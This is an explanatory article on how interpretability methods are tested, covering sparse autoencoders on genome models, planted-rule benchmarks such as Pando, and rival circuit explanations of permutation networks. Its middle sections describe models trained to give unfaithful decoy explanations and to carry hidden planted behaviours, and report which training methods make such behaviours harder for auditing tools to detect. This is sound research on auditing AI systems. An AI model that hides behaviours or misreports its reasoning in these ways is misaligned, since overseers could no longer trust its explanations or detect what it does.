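# Testing interpretability methods in domains where it is unclear what the model knows

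## Why explanations are harder to check in an unfamiliar domain

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Training adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until the outputs fit the data, but those numbers mean very little to a person who looks at them. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out what a trained network has learned and how it reaches its outputs. An interpretability method is any procedure that produces a claim about either.

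Researchers developed most of these methods on text and everyday images, but now also apply them to foundation models (large networks, trained on broad data, that people reuse for many tasks) of proteins, genomes and cells. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) explain the attraction in *From Observation to Insight*. The methods might recover features that correspond to scientific concepts without anyone specifying which concepts to look for. Someone still has to check the result, and with text, people mostly do this by reading the explanation and seeing whether it makes sense. That check fails in an unfamiliar domain, where people cannot say in advance what a model knows.

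### The methods

Some networks need less explaining because they are designed to be interpretable. A concept bottleneck model, a common example, first predicts a list of named concepts (for a photograph of a bird, perhaps "red beak" and "webbed feet") and then computes its answer from those. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that someone has to choose the concepts before training starts. In an unfamiliar domain, there may be nobody who knows which concepts to choose.

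Other methods work on a network after training, and most start from its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen property from activations, such as whether a DNA letter lies inside a gene. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) stresses. Attribution scores how much each input or internal part contributed to an output. Ablation switches off part of the network to see what changes.

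A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that is proposed to represent one thing. Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that approximates activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. The SAE turns activations h into a code z whose entries are mostly zero, then reconstructs h ≈ Dz, where each column of D is one feature. Training keeps the reconstruction error small and z sparse. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) trained SAEs on Geneformer, a foundation model of gene activity in single cells. Each layer describes a gene with 1,152 numbers, and the SAE for that layer used 32 of its 4,608 features at a time.

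Nobody can name that many features by hand, so researchers use automated labelling. A language model compares examples where a feature is active with examples where it is not, and writes a description of the feature. A language model then marks which examples fit the description, and researchers score the description by how closely those marks match the feature's real activity.

### The scores

Much of the evidence on these methods comes as one of two scores. One of them, F1, combines precision, the share of detections that are right, with recall, the share of cases the method finds. Suppose a feature fires on 10 stretches of DNA, 8 of which are binding sites (places where a protein attaches to the DNA), and the catalogue lists 16 such sites in the DNA under study. Precision is 8/10 = 0.8, recall is 8/16 = 0.5, and F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5) = 0.62. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable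 Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) reports good precision but uneven recall for binding-site features in HyenaDNA, a small DNA model.

F1 also counts the two other detections as mistakes, although they could be real sites that nobody has recorded. If they were, the catalogue should list 18 sites, and the feature would score 0.71.

AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose a feature responds to three binding sites with strengths 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and to two ordinary stretches with strengths 0.5 and 0.2. The site has the higher value in five of the six possible pairs of one site and one ordinary stretch, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

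Either score can come from very few cases, and a confidence interval shows how uncertain the score is. If a study were repeated many times, 95 per cent of the 95 per cent confidence intervals would contain the true value. A method that gets 8 of 10 cases right has an interval of roughly 49 to 94 per cent, which includes the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. With 800 of 1,000 right, the interval narrows to about 77 to 82 per cent.

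### Three situations

People may lack the knowledge they need to check an explanation. As Barez and colleagues note, a network that plays chess or Go may have found solutions its developers did not anticipate. In that case, there is no known correct answer to compare the explanation with.

In other cases, people have the relevant knowledge but do not know whether the model has it. Posner and colleagues cite models that predicted the orbits of planets accurately, although researchers who probed them found that they had not learned Newton's mechanics. Explaining those models in terms of gravity would have matched textbook physics but misdescribed how the models worked. Experts are particularly at risk of missing such an error because they may check the explanation against the textbook instead of the model.

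The explanation tool can also cause problems if it was trained on other data. Kendiukhov first trained the Geneformer SAEs on 2,000 cells of K562, a leukaemia cell line. If a biologist applies them to kidney cells and finds no active feature for a biological process, the cells may lack the process, Geneformer may not represent it, or the SAEs' training data may not have included it. These causes can occur together, and in biology they often will. Kendiukhov ran a separate experiment with several tissues to test whether the limits he saw came from the SAEs' training data or from the model.

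### One unlabelled feature, four readings

Take an invented case. A DNA model has learned to predict the next letter of a genome. Researchers train an SAE on its activations and find a feature that fires on 300 stretches, each about twenty letters long, which no catalogue describes. The feature has four possible readings:

- Catalogue gap: biologists know these stretches, perhaps from a paper on one family of genes, and nobody entered them in the catalogue.
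- New knowledge: the stretches do something in living cells that nobody has described.
- Data artefact: the pattern comes from the way people collected the sequences. The model learned it because it helps to predict the training data, but it has no role in any organism.
- Tool artefact: the SAE produced the feature because it lowered the rebuilding error, and the DNA model makes no use of it.

This problem affects many features in real projects. Kendiukhov compared the 20 genes on which each feature fired most strongly with five biological databases. Of 82,525 Geneformer features, 43,241 matched at least one entry, leaving nearly half unmatched. In scGPT, another single-cell model, 69 per cent of features had no match. An unmatched feature could plausibly be an artefact of the tool. Barez and colleagues warn that an SAE used in place of the original network may contain features that the original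 lacks, because two networks can compute the same output in different ways.

A reader can often quickly judge a text feature that matches no concept on a checklist. Peng and colleagues list a language-model feature that fires on English, French and Spanish passages about the Byzantine Empire, and another, from speeches in the US Congress, that fires on people named Katie or Kathryn. Both topics are recognisable even if they are missing from the checklist. Cookie notices copied from web pages look like junk, and passages with nothing in common suggest that the tool may be at fault. Discoveries are also easier to judge in text. Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have named it beforehand, but the researcher may still understand it once it appears. Their example is surprise, which is a familiar concept, though a researcher may not have known that it predicts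 clicks on headlines.

A reader can't tell what a DNA sequence is for from its letters alone. TGACTCA is a binding site for AP-1, a well-studied group of proteins that regulate genes. AGATCGGAAGAGC is the start of an adapter, a synthetic piece that common sequencing kits attach to DNA fragments so that the machine can read them. Only the first has a function in cells. A specialist may know both by heart, but memory doesn't help with 300 stretches that no catalogue lists.

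Automated labelling does not remove the difficulty. *SAE-RNA* (2025), a study of an RNA model, prompts a labelling model with a reference list of known patterns and asks for the letter composition, positions and recurring motifs of the stretches where a feature fires. It also tells the labelling model to describe any new motif "crisply". This is sensible, but the result is still a description of letters. A label such as "Repeats of GU near the end of the sequence" could score highly for picking out the right stretches and still fit all four readings.

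### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it matches what the network computes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the example of a model with an added text generator that is trained on explanations written by people. The generator learns to sound like a person giving reasons, but its training doesn't require those reasons to match the model's computation. The paper calls confusing the two properties dangerous and suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

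When the data is text, an explanation's plausibility is at least weak evidence that it is correct, because the reader can understand the passages without it. A biologist looking at the 300 stretches has little except the label to judge by, and the label will sound convincing if it fits what biologists already believe. A biologist who judges by plausibility is therefore more likely to reject a label that describes something new, and to accept a tool artefact that happened to receive a familiar name.

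Faithfulness is the better standard, but nobody can observe it directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating it as an open problem, because researchers rely on indirect measures with different assumptions, and the results can vary across tasks and models.

### Claims about the model and claims about the world

The claim that the model uses these stretches to predict the next letter is about the network, while the claim that they do something in a cell is about biology. If the feature is a data artefact, only the claim about the network is true. If it is a tool artefact, the claim about the network is false and the biological claim remains open. Both claims are true for a catalogue gap and for new knowledge, which differ only in what people have written down.

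Scientists often want to use claims about a network to support claims about the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a reliable model and a faithful explanation are not enough to justify this inference. They write f for the phenomenon, h\* for the model that approximates it, and g\* for the explanation that approximates the model. Reliability compares the predictions of h\* with the outcomes of f, and faithfulness compares g\* with h\*. Neither comparison examines how f produces its outcomes, so even perfect results on both would not show that the model works as the phenomenon does. For example, a falling barometer predicts storms well, and a faithful explanation of a storm-forecasting model might correctly name the barometer as its main input, but barometers do not cause storms.

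Oh and Jin accept that a model which tracks the world this well has earned some trust in its predictions, but not in claims about mechanism. Those claims need outside support from established theory, evidence from comparable systems whose workings people know, or experiments on the phenomenon itself. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) presents a more hopeful view of whether interpretation can teach people about the world, citing the philosopher Emily Sullivan's view that it can, provided someone can assess the link between model and phenomenon. Assessing that link also takes outside evidence, so the two positions are closer than they look. Such evidence is scarce in an unfamiliar domain.

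Physicists often use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) propose a similar distinction, in which interpretability is about understanding a model's structure and explainability is about connecting that understanding with knowledge of the subject. They regard interpretability without explainability as fairly common. The DNA feature is an example, since researchers could state exactly which letters it responds to but could not connect it with any known biology.

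### What each test can rule out

Each kind of test bears on some of the four readings and leaves others untouched. For the DNA feature, the main options look like this:

| Test | Reading it can rule out | Readings it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the feature off and see whether predictions change more than with a random direction | Tool artefact | Catalogue gap, new knowledge, data artefact |
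| Search other databases and older papers for the stretches | New knowledge, if the search finds them | Catalogue gap, data artefact, tool artefact |
| Look for the stretches in samples that other laboratories sequenced by other techniques | Data artefact, if they appear there too | Catalogue gap, new knowledge, tool artefact |
| Alter the stretches in living cells and measure the effect | Data artefact, if the cells respond | Catalogue gap, new knowledge, tool artefact |

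The random direction in the first row is a control, a comparison case that should fail the test. Without it the result means little, because almost any disturbance of the activations changes the output somewhat. Some ablation tests also need annotations, which are recorded facts about parts of the data. Kendiukhov switched off 50 Geneformer features one at a time and measured how much more the output changed at genes that matched a feature's database entry than at other genes. The median ratio was 2.36. He chose features with rich annotations, and the ratio can't be calculated for a feature with no database entry because it has no matching genes.

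Oh and Jin observe that a match between features and a catalogue of outside annotations confirms an explanation only if the model already tracks the annotated phenomenon. If the model never learned about binding sites, a faithful SAE should find no binding-site features, and the low F1 score would wrongly count against the SAE.

*Genome-Factory* (2025) presents a software library that includes an SAE for genome models. The library relates SAE features to outside measurements, such as whether a motif is present or how long a sequence is. The paper describes the tool as an initial step, not a fully validated instrument for biological discovery. Validation would include measuring how often an SAE reports features that the network does not have. Researchers can count such errors only in a network whose features they already know, most reliably one in which they planted the features themselves.

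## Tests in which the right answer was planted

In a planted test, an experimenter chooses a rule, trains a network until it follows the rule, and hands the network to an investigator who does not know the rule. The investigator applies an interpretability method, and the experimenter compares the result with the rule, so nobody has to judge whether the explanation sounds right.

The experimenter knows how the network behaves, but not necessarily how it computes. The orbit models mentioned earlier predicted planets accurately without Newton's mechanics, and a network can likewise follow a planted rule by some route the experimenter never thought of. The tests below therefore mostly score claims about what decides the output. (Some researchers plant features instead, by building artificial activations from a known list and checking whether an SAE recovers them.)

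### A hospital tag on an X-ray

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in image classifiers. One task was to estimate a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray. They pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of children who had not reached puberty, so the tag predicted the answer even though it had nothing to do with bones. They trained other models on images with vertical stripes or a blurred background.

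To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to images that lacked it and measured how often the prediction switched to the matching class. They counted a model as relying on the signal if the prediction switched more than 85 per cent of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10 per cent of the time for every signal.

They then compared attribution maps, which score each pixel, with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. On their similarity scale, identical images score 1 and two random images score well below 0.1. For tagged hand X-rays, four attribution methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on the shortcut models. On the normal models, which served as the control and did not use the tag, the maps still scored between 0.46 and 0.61 against the same ideal. A user could easily conclude from these maps that a normal model relied on the tag.

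An investigator who doesn't know about the tag may also have only untagged images to look at, and an attribution map can't highlight something that isn't in the image. Concept-based testing, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user names, detected the tag and the stripes when users tested for them, but had trouble detecting the blur even when they tested for it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), the median answer for a shortcut model was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds tested. The explanations raised some doubt, but people did not reject the model. Among participants whom the researchers had warned about possible shortcuts, the median fell to 2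 with the concept-based method and stayed at 3 with the other two. People who study a genome model are usually in the same position as the unwarned group, because they cannot list the artefacts to look for.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more favourable. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on signals the user does not know about, and according to its subtitle, some "may be effective" at detecting them. Later planted tests used text instead of images, often with a language model as the investigator.

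### Functions with a known description

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tests automated labelling on more than 2,000 small functions built for the purpose. Some are formulas or operations on strings of letters. Others imitate parts of a neural network, for example by returning a high value for words about one topic. A language model could run each function on inputs of its choice and then had to describe it. The model had no access to activations, so the benchmark tests only the describing step.

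One function responded to words about road transport. GPT-4, the strongest language model tested, found that "car", "bus" and "motorcycle" all scored above 0.95 and described the function as selective for ground transportation vehicles. But GPT-4 had also tried "train", which scored only 0.13 even though trains are ground transportation. The descriptions often captured a function's general behaviour but missed local exceptions, such as Asian countries in a function that otherwise returns a country's capital. GPT-4 working alone failed to describe 48 per cent of the functions adequately.

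GPT-4 is long out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to current labelling models. Another result from the experiment matters more for unfamiliar domains. GPT-4's success rate on the topic functions rose from 56 to 89 per cent when Schwettmann and colleagues gave it ten starting words, two of them related to the hidden topic. Without these, it tended to start with simple words such as "apple" and "dog", which are no help in identifying a function that responds to spiders. People had written the lists that the related words came from, which they could not do for a DNA feature that nobody understands.

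### A planted decision tree

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested methods for looking inside a network. They trained 720 copies of Google's Gemma 2, a small open language model with 2 billion parameters, to answer yes or no according to a hidden decision tree. The questions were about buying a car, choosing a film, or deciding whether a request to an AI system breaks a policy. Each input listed ten fields, such as a car's colour, price and horsepower, and the tree used one to four of them.

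Here is an invented tree with two fields:

- If the car is new, buy it when the price is below $60,000.
- If the car is used, buy it when the price is below $45,000.

Suppose half the cars are new and prices are spread evenly between $5,000 and $100,000. Condition changes the answer only for cars priced between $45,000 and $60,000, which make up 15/95, or about 16 per cent, of the total. If an investigator sees ten random cars, the chance that none falls in this range is 0.84¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. An investigator who saw none might reasonably propose a single cut-off of $52,500. That rule would be wrong for used cars just below the cut-off and new cars just above it, about 8 per cent of all cars.

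So the investigator would predict 92 per cent of decisions correctly after finding only one of the two fields. Precision on the fields would be 1, recall 0.5 and F1 0.67. This is why Zhong and colleagues report both prediction accuracy and scores on the fields. An attribution method that gave "condition" a high value would point the investigator to the missing half of the rule.

The models also differed in how they were trained to explain their answers. A third were trained to add the true reason after each answer. With the tree above, such a model might answer yes and add that the car is new and costs less than $60,000. Another third were trained to give a reason taken from a decoy tree with entirely different fields, perhaps colour and fuel economy. The rest were trained to answer only yes or no. Every model had to give the planted answer on more than 95 per cent of new inputs to be included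 in the test.

Every method was then tested the same way. The investigator, a language model, received ten random inputs with the trained model's answers, plus the output of one interpretability tool for those inputs. It wrote a rule, and another language model applied the rule to 90 further inputs. Accuracy is the share of those 90 on which the rule's answer matched the trained model's. The baseline used the same procedure without any tool, and a tool's value is its gain in accuracy over that baseline.

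The methods differ in what they add to the ten answers. The plain gradient measures how much a tiny change to each input word would shift the balance between yes and no, and RelP (relevance patching) modifies this calculation. The logit lens translates the activations of intermediate layers into words. The SAE method lists the features that contributed most, with their automatically generated labels. Circuit tracing draws a graph of features from the input to the answer. Two further rows don't use the network's internals. In one, the investigator also receives the model's own explanation. The other is a program that relies on the fact that the rule is a decision tree. It generates 200,000 random trees, keeps those that fit the ten answers and takes a vote among them.

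| Added to the ten answers | Accuracy, no explanations (%) | Accuracy, faithful explanations (%) | Accuracy, unfaithful explanations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
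| Vote among decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Among the tools that look inside the model, only the two gradient methods consistently beat the baseline. When the models gave no explanations, RelP beat it by 4.7 points and the plain gradient by 2.9. Each accuracy has a 90 per cent confidence interval of about two points either way, so the plain gradient's interval overlaps the baseline's, while RelP's is just above it. The comparison is probably somewhat more reliable than these intervals suggest, because all methods were tested on the same models and the same ten inputs.

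The last row shows that knowing the rule was a decision tree, without access to the network, helped about as much as the plain gradient did. In an unfamiliar domain, though, nobody knows what form the rule takes.

RelP did better at identifying fields than at predicting answers. Its F1 for the fields was 0.78 when models gave no explanations, compared with 0.62 for the baseline and 0.63 for the SAE method. With four-field trees, every method's accuracy fell to around 60 per cent, not far above guessing, but RelP still had an F1 of 0.57, compared with the baseline's 0.34. It often showed which fields mattered even when ten examples were too few to work out the thresholds.

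### Sensible labels for the wrong features

One of the models followed a single rule, which was to buy the car if it was used. For a used BMW, RelP scored "condition" highest at 7.85, but "price" was close at 6.82. The SAE features with the largest contributions had labels about programming code and about artistic or cultural expressions. When Zhong and colleagues kept only features whose labels contained relevant keywords, the list looked much better, with labels about car features and conditions, the BMW brand and automobile safety.

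Those labels may well describe what the features respond to. But a feature for the BMW brand fires on a description of a BMW whether or not the brand affects the decision, so the investigator could not tell whether the model used what it represented.

Zhong and colleagues measured this problem across 80 car models. They scored each field with each method and calculated how much of the variation in the scores depended on whether the field was part of the rule. This share was 56 per cent for RelP and 19 per cent for the plain gradient, but no more than 2.3 per cent for the logit lens and the SAE variants. The SAE scores identified which fields belonged to the rule no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.5.

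A poor choice of SAE features might have explained this, so they tried several ways of selecting features, which made little difference. They also had a coding agent spend about 25 hours searching for improvements. It tried 78 variants, and the best gained only one or two points of accuracy over RelP, mostly within the margin of error.

### Reading a model and asking it

The highest accuracy in the table, 81.8 per cent, came when the models gave faithful explanations and the investigator simply read them. Investigators with any of the tools did worse. Studies that don't control what the model will say can therefore mislead. Suppose one group of investigators uses an SAE and also talks freely with a model that explains itself honestly, while a comparison group does neither. The first group will do better, and the improvement may be credited to the SAE when it came from the model's explanations.

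Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder and put a limit on it. Let D be the ten answers, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. Write Acc\* for the accuracy of the best possible investigator with the given information. Then

0 ≤ Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The quantity I measures how much the tool's output reveals about Y beyond what the other three already reveal. If the explanation states the complete rule, I is zero and even a perfect tool adds nothing. In the two-field tree above, this would happen if the model had already named both price limits. A large I doesn't guarantee a gain, because it only raises the maximum possible gain. The formula also describes an ideal investigator, and a real one can be distracted by a circuit graph equivalent in length to two hundred thousand words.

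The actual cut-off was about 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Circuit tracing scored below the baseline in two of the three conditions, although the intervals overlap.

Asking the model fails when its explanations are unfaithful. The investigator who read such explanations scored 73.1 per cent, slightly below the one who didn't, and named decoy fields more often than chance would predict. Zhong and colleagues are also concerned that an investigator can often get the answer by asking in AuditBench, a 2026 collection of language models with hidden behaviours, because it doesn't limit the number of questions or control what the models reveal.

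A DNA model can't explain its predictions in words, but an investigator can change a few letters of a sequence and see how the prediction changes. A fair test of an SAE on such a model would therefore compare it with an investigator who gets the same number of predictions but has no access to the activations. The test should also account for the labelling model's training on biology textbooks, since a correct label may reflect that training more than the feature.

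### The same behaviour, trained in different ways

The Pando models all learned their rules through a short extra round of training on examples of the decision. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) investigated how much the choice of training method affects the result. A model organism is a model that researchers have trained to show some behaviour so that they can study it.

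Researchers planted three harmless behaviours in two small language models: a set of false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to military matters. They trained each behaviour in seven ways. Six added it to a finished model, using example conversations, documents that mention the behaviour indirectly, or pairs of better and worse answers, each with or without unrelated text mixed in. The seventh added it during the model's original training on pairs of answers, where the altered or added pairs made up less than 2.5 per cent of the data.

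A behaviour that appears more often is easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the training until the models taught the same behaviour showed it about equally often. Most of the rates ended up within six percentage points of one another. Differences in the scores should then come mainly from how each model learned the behaviour.

One of the tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Investigators who used it identified the behaviour 41.1 per cent of the time in the directly trained models. Szablewski and colleagues also passed the behaviour on to "student" models by training them on text that the directly trained models had produced. Investigators using the oracle identified the behaviour in the students 16.3 per cent of the time, and only 5.6 per cent of the time if the original model had learned from pairs of answers.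 Working the behaviour into the original training also tended to make it hard to find.

The added training may leave traces of its own. The training texts have an unnatural style, and a tool may detect that style along with the behaviour. A student model trained only on its teacher's ordinary answers doesn't inherit these traces. If this is right, interpretability methods succeed on planted behaviours partly because they detect traces of the planting.

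There is no simple correction. Mixing in unrelated text, which earlier work had found to hide a behaviour, made the oracle's task harder in two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and changed it little in the other four. New training data for the submarine habit changed the scores even though the habit was equally strong. The ranking of training methods also differed between behaviours and between the two base models. Shuffling the training data made little difference, but this was checked only for the cake beliefs, which were hard to detect anyway. The paper advises benchmark builders to plant each behaviour in several ways, match its strength and include students.

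By that standard, the evidence for the ranking in Pando is narrow. Zhong and colleagues repeated part of their test with general text mixed into the training, and the gradient methods stayed ahead. But they always added the rule to a model that was already trained, whereas a genome model learns whatever it knows about binding sites gradually, from the same data as everything else. The closest method that Szablewski and colleagues tried was to include the behaviour in the original training. This often made the behaviour harder to detect than adding it afterwards did.

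Their best results also generally came from comparing a model with an earlier version of itself, from before it learned the behaviour. Biologists can't make this comparison for a genome model's knowledge of binding sites, because they have no copy of the model that lacks only that knowledge.

### Rules that people could write down

Someone has to write a planted rule before a network can learn it. In the decision-tree test, the names of the ten fields appear in the input, so an attribution method only needs to add up the scores of the words in each field. A genome has no such list of fields. A DNA model might use a combination of letters, spacing and surrounding sequence that no biologist has named, so an investigator would have no field to score and no term to use in a planted rule. Success on a planted tree shows that a method can pick out what matters from a known list, but it is weak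 evidence that the method would reveal something nobody has listed. Zhong and colleagues propose harder tests, with rules that depend on hidden or combined properties of the input.

They reply that failure is still informative. If a method can't recover a short rule about named fields in a small model, it is unlikely to work in a real case, where the rules are longer and nobody has labelled the parts. This is a good argument if the planted test is easier for the method in question, but for SAEs that is uncertain. The SAEs in this test were trained on the original Gemma 2, before it learned any of the rules, so they may have lacked features for what the extra training added. Researchers studying a DNA model would normally train the SAE on that model. The logit lens gives clearer evidence because it needs no training of its own, and it did no better than the baseline.

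## Rival explanations of one network, judged by proof

Researchers can know exactly what a network does and read every one of its weights, yet still disagree about how it works. Between 2023 and 2024, three teams gave three different explanations of small networks trained to combine two permutations into a third. The third team also tested the explanations more strictly than the others had, by trying to turn them into mathematical proofs.

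### The task

A permutation rearranges objects in a row. Three objects have six permutations, and we can name each one by the row it produces from ABC: ABC (no change), BAC, ACB, CBA, BCA and CAB.

Applying one permutation after another is equivalent to applying a single permutation. For example, the permutation CBA reverses a row of three objects, and BAC swaps the first two places. Reversing ABC gives CBA, and then swapping the first two places gives BCA, so the combined permutation is BCA. A set of permutations is a permutation group if combining any two members gives another member. The six permutations of three objects form the group S3, and the 120 permutations of five objects form S5.

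The network receives two permutations, x and y, and outputs the result of doing y first and then x, written xy. S5 has 14,400 such pairs, and the two later studies trained their networks on 40 per cent of them. The networks first memorise the training pairs and only much later start to get the others right.

Each hidden neuron has one learned number l(x) for every possible x and another, r(y), for every possible y. It adds the two and passes on the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise (a rule called ReLU). A third learned number, u(z), determines how much the neuron's output adds to the score of each candidate answer z:

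score(z) = bias(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) · max(0, lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y)).

The network's answer is the z with the highest score. Explaining the network requires showing what the numbers l, r and u represent and why combining them gives the right permutation the highest score.

### Multiplying matrices

A representation assigns each permutation a square matrix so that multiplying two of the matrices corresponds to combining their permutations. The simplest kind has a 1 in row p and column o if object o ends up in place p, and zeros elsewhere. The matrix for BAC has rows (0 1 0), (1 0 0), (0 0 1), and the matrix for CBA has rows (0 0 1), (0 1 0), (1 0 0). Multiplying them in that order gives the rows (0 1 0), (0 0 1), (1 0 0), which is the matrix for BCA.

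These matrices have a redundant part, because they all leave a vector with three equal entries unchanged. Removing that direction leaves a representation by 2×2 matrices that cannot be split further, called an irreducible representation. The same step turns the 5×5 matrices of S5 into 4×4 ones, known as the standard representation. S5 has seven irreducible representations, including this one and the sign, which is 1 if a permutation takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number.

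Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network looks up such matrices for x and y, multiplies them, and multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate z. Each z's score is the trace of the final matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries. If z is the right answer, the final matrix is the identity (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere), which has the largest possible trace.

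They had a good deal of evidence for this. In their main S5 network, the traces for the standard and sign representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in the 120 scores. The same two representations explained nearly all of the numbers l and r, with the standard one alone explaining 93 per cent. They could recover the 4×4 matrix for xy almost exactly from the hidden neurons' activations. When they removed the part of the activations corresponding to this matrix, the network's loss (a measure of error) rose from almost zero to 7.55. Guessing evenly among 120 answers would give a loss of about 4.8. Removing the parts that the explanation treated as noise did not increase the loss.

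### Counting cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) copied this setup and reached a different conclusion. Their explanation uses subgroups, which are smaller groups inside a group. For example, ABC and BAC, the two permutations that leave C in third place, form a subgroup of S3. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed permutation gives a coset. Doing CBA after ABC and BAC gives CBA and CAB, the two permutations that put C first. Doing CBA before them gives CBA and BCA, the two that put A third. Repeating this for every fixed permutation, and for the subgroups that leave A or B in place, gives nine different sets of two permutations, one for each object in each place.

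A neuron can detect such a set by addition alone. Take an invented neuron for the coset "C second" in S3:

- Let r(y) be −2, 0 or 2 if y puts C in first, second or third place.
- Let l(x) be 2, 0 or −2 if x fills the second place with whatever stood first, second or third.

With y = CBA and x = BAC, r is −2 and l is 2, so the sum is zero, and the result, BCA, has C second. A nonzero sum would mean that C was in another position. When the neuron fires, it raises the scores of answers outside its coset more than those inside, so every answer that puts C second gets a lower score relative to the rest. ReLU sets negative sums to zero, but a partner neuron with all signs reversed can detect them.

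Suppose nine such pairs of neurons worked as perfect switches, each adding one point to every answer outside its coset when it fired. Each answer would then score three points plus the number of cosets it shares with the right answer. If the right answer is BCA, the count looks like this:

| Candidate answer | Cosets shared with BCA | Count |
|---|---|---|
| BCA | B first, C second, A third | 3 |
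| BAC | B first | 1 |
| ACB | C second | 1 |
| CBA | A third | 1 |
| ABC | None | 0 |
| CAB | None | 0 |

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the permutations of six objects. For more than 99.2 per cent of neurons, the neuron's values varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than across all the permutations, and usually they hardly varied within a coset at all. Removing the neurons without this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks. The researchers found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers.

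### Why the same evidence fitted both accounts

The counts in the table are also traces of permutation matrices. The trace of a permutation matrix is the number of objects it leaves in place, so the trace for xyz⁻¹ is the number of places where xy and z have the same object, which is the number of cosets they share. Subtracting 1 for the redundant direction gives 2, 0, 0, 0, −1 and −1, the traces of the 2×2 matrices. A network that counts these cosets will therefore produce the scores Chughtai and colleagues predicted, without multiplying any matrices.

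The weights overlap in the same way. An entry in the matrix for y is 1 if a certain object is in a certain place, that is, if y belongs to a certain coset. The values −2, 0 and 2 in the invented neuron are a weighted sum of the three entries in the column for C. Because these values add up to zero, the redundant direction cancels and only the 2×2 representation remains. A researcher who measures how much of the weights this representation explains will get 100 per cent for a neuron built entirely from cosets.

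Stander and colleagues proved more generally that a list of values that is constant on the cosets of a subgroup can involve only the irreducible representations that appear when the whole group permutes those cosets. For the subgroup that leaves one object in place, these are the redundant direction and the standard representation. But S5 has 156 subgroups, many of which involve several representations, and Stander and colleagues could not explain why each coset circuit in their networks used only one.

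They also changed the networks deliberately to see whether the effects matched their account. They call these experiments causal interventions, and they became confident in their account only after running them. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later repeated the interventions on networks trained to add numbers on a clock with 53 hours. Because 53 is prime, this group has only trivial subgroups, so networks trained on it can't use the coset method and make a good control.

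| Change to the network | Accuracy on S5 (%) | Accuracy on the 53-hour clock (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99 | 99.55 |
| Exchange the weights for x and y | 1 | 3.85 |
| Reverse the sign of one set of weights | 0 | 0 |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100 | 99.69 |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100 | 99.88 |

The results go in the same direction in both columns. Stander and colleagues had considered the last change especially informative because it reduced the loss, which the matrix account gave no reason to expect. But it also reduced the loss on the clock. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them was weak evidence for it because networks that worked differently also passed.

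### Triangles and rho-sets

Wu and colleagues looked more closely at which combinations of matrix entries each neuron used. The 2×2 matrices of S3 are the rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle, so each one permutes the triangle's three corners. The vectors pointing to those corners form a rho-set, a set of vectors that the matrices of a representation ρ (rho) permute. For the standard representation of S5, the smallest useful rho-set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

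Each neuron takes two vectors b and b′ from the rho-set, which may be the same one, and a vector a that it shares with the other neurons of its circuit. Apart from scaling, its numbers are

l(x) = b · ρ(x)a,  r(y) = −a · ρ(y)b′,  u(z) = −b · ρ(z)b′.

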